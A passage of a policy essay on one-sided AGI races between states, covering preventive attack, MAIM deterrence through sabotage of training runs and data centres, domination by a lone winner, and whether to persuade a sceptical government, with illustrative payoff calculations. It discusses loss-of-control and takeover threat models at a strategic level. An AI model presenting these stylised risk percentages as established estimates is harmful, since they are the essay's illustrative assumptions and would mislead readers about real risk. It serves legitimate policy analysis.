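But a government with no foreign rival may still have domestic companies that race each other. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. In 2025, companies typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Brundage attributes this change partly to competition. A one-sided race between governments would not remove that pressure unless the leading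 government also restrained its own companies.

The leading state may also not realise that it is racing alone. If it wrongly thinks its rival shares its timelines, it starts in year 1, and the chance of disaster is 41 per cent. Rendall and colleagues describe a belief in the United States that a race is already under way. In 2024, a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If Beijing has long timelines, such a programme could create the risks of a shared race even though China is not racing.

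### Preventive attack

The usual explanation for preventive attacks is a commitment problem. James Fearon set out the argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Suppose states A and B divide something worth 100, and each now holds half. Once A has AGI, it will be able to force B down to 20. A war today would leave B with 50 on average, minus 15 lost in the fighting. B expects 35 from war and 20 from waiting, so it attacks.

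Both would prefer a deal in which A kept its programme and promised to leave B with at least 40. But nothing would force A to keep this promise once it had AGI, and B knows it. So B attacks if its coming loss of power, here 30, exceeds the losses from war. This can happen even if B understands A's strength and intentions correctly.

Timelines matter because B does not have to attack this year if it can attack next year. Suppose B's half is worth 5 a year, the discount rate is 10 per cent, and B thinks A has a probability h of getting AGI each year. If B never attacks, its position is worth

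(5 + 20h) / (0.1 + h)

If c is the cost of war, attacking is worth 50 − c. B should therefore attack only if

c < 30h / (0.1 + h)

If B puts h at 5 per cent, it attacks only if it would lose less than 10 from war. At 40 per cent, it attacks if it would lose less than 24. Long timelines therefore make the waiting state less willing to attack. A sceptical B that would lose 15 from war, for example, would leave A's programme alone.

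If a striking result then persuades B to raise its estimate from 5 to 40 per cent, B becomes willing to attack, although neither side's armed forces have changed. B's belief that AGI was far off can thus postpone a confrontation but make it harder to resolve, because B has little time left for other responses. Suppose A will have AGI in year 3, and B expected it in year 15 until the end of year 2. B might have used three years' notice to build data centres, stockpile chips or negotiate limits, but with one year left, sabotage and military force may be the only measures that would work in time.

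There are good reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. That attitude could lead them to neglect the risk of losing control of AI, but it also makes a preventive war less likely. An attack might also fail. If it had only an even chance of stopping A's programme, the largest loss B would accept to launch it, at a 40 per cent estimate, would fall from 24 to 12. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, so a war could do them far more harm than any loss of power.

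However, states have risked nuclear war before to avoid falling behind. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) cites President Kennedy's estimate that the Cuban Missile Crisis had between a one-in-three and an even chance of escalating to nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Such evidence would also be the most likely to change a sceptic's mind, so the sceptic might be persuaded just when an attack was most tempting.

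China might also choose an attack short of war. AI Frontiers suggests it could damage American data centres or chip plants with cyberattacks or a limited strike, hoping not to provoke full nuclear retaliation. In the example, if sabotage took only 5 off B's payoff and was sure to work, B would choose it even with an estimate of 5 per cent a year. Long timelines therefore offer much less protection against small, deniable attacks than against open war.

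Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war, and judged war unlikely, but more likely as a way to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The same calculation may explain why. Suppose A has AGI and holds 80, but would fall back to 50 if B caught up. A has as much to lose as B did, and its new weapons might reduce its wartime losses from 15 to 5. It would then attack even if it thought B had only a 5 per cent chance of catching up each year.

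If Burdette and Demelash are right, a one-sided race creates a danger after one side has won. A sceptic that starts late will probably take longer to catch up, so the winner has a monopoly to protect for longer. In a close race, both states might reach AGI within months of each other, and neither would have much of a monopoly to defend.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), a scheme for deterring a race by threatening sabotage. They argue that a state watching its rival approach superintelligence is in danger either from the system, if the rival loses control of it, or from the rival, if it keeps control. The state therefore has reason to disable the project, first by quietly corrupting training runs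 and, if necessary, by destroying equipment.

A state that expected this response would not bid for dominance. The scheme's main attraction is that it requires neither trust nor a treaty. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* treats the argument partly as a forecast that great powers will attack a rival's data centres or power supplies because they fear for their survival, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a policy.

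The threat of attack deters crash programmes best when both states expect the payoff soon, because each knows from the beginning that starting one would provoke an attack. A sceptical state sees little worth attacking, so its rival can start without fear. By the time the sceptic changes its mind, the programme is under way, and the sceptic must either persuade a rival that has already spent a fortune to stop or carry out the attack.

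In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat of attack would be credible even between states that agreed on when superintelligence would arrive. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI facilities in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other's progress would be too unreliable to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it, so the threat gives a racing state a reason to go faster.

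Mazarr also rejects the comparison with nuclear deterrence. In the Cold War, each side could retaliate after being hit, which made a first strike pointless. Under MAIM, stability would depend on the constant possibility of a first strike. Each side would watch the other intensely for signs of a breakthrough, and a mistake could start a war. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) mentions numerous false reports of a nuclear attack by American or Soviet warning systems, and a missile launch is much easier to define than a dangerous advance in AI.

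Mazarr expects superintelligence to come in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give either side complete dominance. Mazarr's alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", combines promises not to attack the other's AI programme with better intelligence gathering, continued investment and protection against attacks and accidents. It suits states that notice each small step, but a sceptical state might ignore many of them and then react suddenly to their combined effect. Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold, or belief in one, could still tempt a state to attack.

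Frelinger and Mueller give resilience a similar role in their "AGI Rideout" strategy. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster however the technology develops, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A government can therefore adopt it without knowing whether AGI is three or fifteen years away.

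In the main example, Rideout raises the value of following. If the sceptic thinks following is worth −60, its rival is forced to start at once, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If the sceptic thinks it is worth 15, the chance is 18 per cent. But the lower risk depends on the *sceptic's* value of following. An American Rideout would reassure an American government that feared coming second, but it would not make China feel any safer about doing so. If China is the sceptic, the United States therefore has an interest in Chinese resilience as well as its own.

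Resilience also changes what an attack could achieve. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller distinguishes between making an attack fail, threatening to punish it, and making peace more attractive. Punishment is difficult when a state cannot prove who corrupted its training run or killed its scientist, so it has to rely more on the other two. But if A's programme is impossible to sabotage, a sceptic that changes its mind late has fewer ways to respond and may put all its resources into catching up.

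### Domination by an uncontested winner

A one-sided race may be most dangerous if it succeeds. Two states that reach AGI together can each limit what the other does with it, whereas a lone winner may have no equal for years. AI Frontiers argues that the danger would extend to the winner's own citizens, because a system strong enough to defeat other great powers would also be stronger than the courts, the legislature and the army at home. Whoever controlled it could ignore them, and a coup or a single corrupt official might be enough to end a democracy. A crash programme would make this worse, because its secrecy would keep the public unaware until the new system was in place.

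It is uncertain how much power the winner would have. Fearon, whose 1995 article explained the commitment problem, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would not overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear state, an attacker would have to find and destroy nearly all of its weapons on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep their controls off computer networks and find other ways to deliver them. Even a much richer and stronger state could not then safely invade it. On this view, China would lose influence by coming second but keep its independence.

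If leaders accepted Fearon's argument, the danger of preventive attack would fall too. In the earlier example, suppose AGI would force B down only to 40 instead of 20. With an estimate of 40 per cent a year, B would attack only if war cost less than 8, compared with 24 before. But a state that wrongly thought its nuclear weapons were about to become useless might still attack.

A clear lead may also make a state safer, because a state whose nearest rival is years behind can stop to test its systems, whereas a state only a few weeks ahead may feel that it cannot. Suppose A starts in year 5 with a three-year lead and can use any part of it for further safety research.

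| Years of lead spent on safety | Chance of disaster | Years of lead left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3 |
| 1 | 15% | 2 |
| 2 | 12% | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | 0 |

The argument holds for accidents, but A must give up some of its lead to gain safety, and it loses its dominance if it uses the whole lead for caution. A government that started the race to dominate would probably give up the least. It might also doubt that its lead would last. Rendall and colleagues note the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and a leader that expected a rival to steal its work would have little reason to pause.

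Someone who mainly fears accidents should prefer that a cautious government has a long lead, but someone who mainly fears domination might prefer a close race, even though the rivals would rush more.

### Whether a shorter wait would be safer

In a chapter of the same collection, *Racing Toward Clarity*, Sarah Kreps disputes the view that waiting reduces the danger. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states know that something important is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. One state's precautions look like preparations for an attack, so the other responds in kind. Kreps compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster route to AGI would shorten the dangerous period.

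Kreps adds that AGI could make crises easier to manage once it exists. Governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If several states ran such forecasts with similar assumptions, they might at least agree about the likely consequences of each move.

To test the argument, we can add a yearly risk of war that lasts until the first move. The next table combines this risk with the formula for accidents and treats a war as equally bad as an accident. The first move comes in year 1 when both states have short timelines, and in year 5 when one of them is a sceptic.

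| Yearly risk of war while waiting | Total risk, first move in year 1 | Total risk, first move in year 5 | Safest date for the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 18% | As late as possible |
| 2% | 42% | 26% | Year 8.5 |
| 5% | 44% | 36% | Year 4.6 |
| 10% | 47% | 51% | Year 2.0 |
| 20% | 52% | 70% | At once |

The shared rush is safer only if waiting carries a risk of war above about 8 per cent a year. That seems high, though not impossible. At that rate, the superpowers would have had about a 1 in 4 chance of avoiding war with each other from 1945 to 1962, as they did. The table's assumption that the risk of war ends with the first move also favours Kreps. If Burdette and Demelash are right about monopolies, much of that risk begins later.

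Better information would prevent a war that started from a misunderstanding, but it may not prevent the wars that Fearon and Powell describe. In their argument, B attacks because it can see exactly how strong A is and how strong A will become. B's fear of decline is well founded, so better information might hasten the war.

Kreps's case also assumes that governments can follow each other's progress through published tests, the size of training runs and the energy use of data centres, which a race might make impossible. Kreps acknowledges that a state might keep its progress secret if it thought this would give it an advantage. Brundage, in the same collection, regards speed itself as the problem. Their disagreement is partly about timelines. Writing in 2025, Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, which would make the period of uncertainty very long. Brundage's forecast for computer-based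 work was 2027. If that is right, the period of uncertainty is much shorter, so a faster race could reduce it by much less, and there is much less time to make the technology safe.

Openness looks more useful than speed in a one-sided race. If the sceptic can follow its rival's progress month by month, it is likely to change its mind gradually, which gives both sides more time to adjust than a faster programme would.

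### Whether to persuade the sceptic

An adviser who is convinced that AGI is near could make an agreement possible by telling the sceptical government, but could also start a scramble. The newsletter Import AI raised this problem when it discussed *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a revised version of the paper by Burdette and Demelash. War is more likely if government leaders believe in powerful AI, although most people would immediately say that governments should know the truth.

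The best argument for persuasion is that the state already rushing, A, has almost no reason to negotiate with a sceptic. If B is a sceptic with a peak in year 10, the two states already get 54 out of a possible 55 points by A's forecast, so A can gain at most 1 point from any agreement, leaving aside the risk of disaster.

If B shares A's timelines from the start, a race leaves each with 15, or 30 in total. An agreement to wait until year 6 and decide by lot who leads would give each 27.5 on average. Persuading the sceptic therefore raises the total gain from an agreement from 1 point to 25. It also removes the rushing state's advantage, which gives that state a reason to negotiate.

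But persuading B might not lead to an agreement. Suppose B becomes convinced in year 3. If talks then fail, the chance of disaster is 27 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if B had remained sceptical. If talks succeed and both wait until year 10, the chance of disaster is 7 per cent. Persuasion therefore reduces the risk only if the chance of a lasting agreement is above 44 per cent, or above 58 per cent if failure can also lead to two programmes with separate risks.

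Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* discusses a detailed plan for an agreement on AI. The people who wrote the plan give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and they estimate a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The odds would presumably be better if both governments already took AGI seriously. But Friedman's main criticism would still apply, which is that two states can share an interest in avoiding catastrophe without having a bargain that both would want to keep.

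Whether such a bargain is possible depends partly on inspection. AI Frontiers argues that a superintelligence project would need so much computing power that intelligence agencies could distinguish it from ordinary AI work. If both states strongly preferred restraint, they could tolerate some doubt about cheating. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are less hopeful about inspecting AI in general, because civilian and military systems are often identical and inspectors would have to look deep into each country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisable instead of trying to limit AI itself. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) opposes arms control and stresses how much AI could add to a state's power.

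What the sceptic comes to believe also matters. *Against racing to AGI* represents the usual case for racing with a set of payoffs. A state gets 3 if neither races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If any race also creates a danger that lowers each state's payoff by 2, racing alone is worth only 2, and a state that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. The paper uses its numbers only to rank the outcomes, and the ranking is what matters here. AI Frontiers calls this a "trust dilemma" because each state races only if it thinks the other will.

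A government that hears only that AGI is near may conclude that it could soon win the prize, and that its rival is about to take it. If it also believes that AGI could escape human control, it has a reason to want both programmes to stop. As in the suicide region, that reason matters little to a state that is certain its rival will go ahead regardless. It is therefore better for rivals to agree that they share the danger, and to find some way of checking on each other, before trying to agree on when AGI will arrive. A government can accept that AGI would be dangerous without agreeing that it will arrive soon, as some Chinese writers on the subject already do.

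A government may not believe a warning from its rival. In a RAND exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, participants playing out American responses to a Chinese AGI programme found that they had to judge whether the technical claims implicit in the programme's timelines were true. They were also told that a leading American company said it had reached AGI and wanted government support. Beijing would have the same difficulty judging forecasts from American companies that benefit from sounding close to success. Joint technical tests or findings by Beijing's own scientists would be more convincing.

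AI was on the agenda for Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). A paper from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a Beijing university, argues that AI safety should be an important topic at high-level meetings because accidents and attacks in one country can quickly affect others. The two governments can discuss those dangers without either accepting the other's timelines.

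A could not keep its forecast secret for long by staying silent. A crash programme is hard to hide, so starting one reveals part of the forecast, and each new system reveals more. If B learns this way, it may change its mind suddenly and late, when sabotage is the quickest response. If B instead moves its forecast from year 10 to year 9 before year 4, A starts in year 4 and the chance of disaster is 22 per cent. That is higher than the 18 per cent if B stays sceptical, but lower than the 27 per cent if B suddenly changes its mind in year 3.
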